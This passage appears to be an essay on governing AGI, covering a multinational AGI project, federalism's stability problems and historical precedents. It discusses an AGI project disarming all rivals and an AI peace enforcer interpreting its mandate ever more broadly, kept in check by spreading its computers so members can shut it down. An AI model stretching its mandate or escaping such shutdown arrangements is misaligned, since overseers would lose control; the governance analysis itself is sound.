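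These designs assume that governments have time to choose one. In MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the first project to build AGI might become a world government by default. AI could improve so fast that the project's owners could automate most of the economy, disarm every other military and stop anyone from catching up. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is less likely to end up in this position, because its government could seize control of it. They hold their conclusions weakly, but think that this possibility strengthens the case for:

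- a project run by several democratic governments;
- fixed, weighted votes for each country, so that no member gains power by creating millions of digital citizens;
- a temporary agreement, which the members must renegotiate after a set number of years;
- large benefits for countries outside the project, and believable promises to respect their sovereignty.

The note illustrates the value of several governments with a simple calculation. If each of four leaders has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, and all four would have to agree, the risk is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. But the leaders may not be independent. If there is even a 5% chance that one crisis or political movement turns all of them towards autocracy, the risk is about thirty times higher. One commenter on the note made much the same objection and wanted a world government designed to survive many failures at once.

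Temporary agreements have worked before. MacAskill and Hadshar mention Intelsat, the organization that ran the first international communications satellites. Its members began with an interim agreement in 1964, under which an American company held most of the votes, and replaced it in 1973 with one that reduced American control. The Americans could accept this loss of control over satellites, but a government that gave up control of an AI able to disarm everyone else would be losing far more.

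### Whether a limited centre stays limited

In *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), the political scientists Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast describe two dangers that every federation faces. The centre may overpower the members, or the members may undermine the federation by not doing their share. A remedy for either tends to worsen the other.

Suppose that a peacekeeping force protects ten equally strong countries, each with a strength of 10, and that the stronger side always wins.

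| Strength of the peacekeeping force | Most countries it can defeat together | Countries needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3 | 4 |
| 75 | 7 | 8 |

The weaker force cannot stop four countries that break the peace together. The stronger one can, but if it abuses its power, eight countries have to resist at the same time, and none wants to act first. De Figueiredo and Weingast think a constitution helps because it defines abuse in advance, so each member can expect the others to react to it.

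A federation's centre can be too weak or grow too strong, and American history offers examples of both dangers. Before 1787, Congress could ask the states for money but could not make them pay, and they sent less than half of what it requested. The new constitution strengthened the centre, and federal spending grew from about 3% of national income in 1929 to 23% in 2024. The political scientist William Riker claimed in *Federalism* (1964) that national rulers in a centralized federation have more influence than the members and use it to gain still more, while in a looser federation the members gradually gain at the centre's expense.

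Riker's claim fits the United States better than some other federations. Canada's 1867 constitution let the federal government cancel any provincial law, but it has not done so since 1943. The Swiss federal government's power to collect income tax and value added tax expires on a fixed date, currently the end of 2035, unless voters extend it, as they did in 2018 by 84% to 16%. So a central government can remain limited for generations. In both countries, though, the provinces or cantons have their own taxes and officials, and voters can remove the national government.

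An enforcer limited to keeping the peace would have to decide what threatens peace. The United Nations Security Council has this power, and it has extended the idea from invasions to civil wars, terrorism and, in 2014, an Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Each of its five permanent members can veto a decision, which has limited the Council's power but also stopped it from preventing many wars. In 1942 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress's authority over trade between states let the federal government penalize an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, for growing too much wheat, even wheat he used on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national price.

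An AI enforcer could interpret "peace" just as broadly without being ambitious, since a chemistry course could help someone make a weapon and a district's new computer centre could train a rival AI. MacAskill (2025) warns in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that a world that agreed to only a few minimal norms could move step by step into full lock-in without anybody planning it. He also hopes that the process can lead to good outcomes, such as a one-month pause in AI development leading to a longer one, or a one-year constitution giving people time to write a better one. A reader replied that a series of ever longer constitutions might itself lead gradually to lock-in.

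An AI enforcer might also not need the soldiers and officials whose disobedience has ended other regimes. Designers could keep it dependent on its ten member countries by spreading the computers it runs on among them, so that any four could shut it down. But four countries planning a war could then shut it down too.
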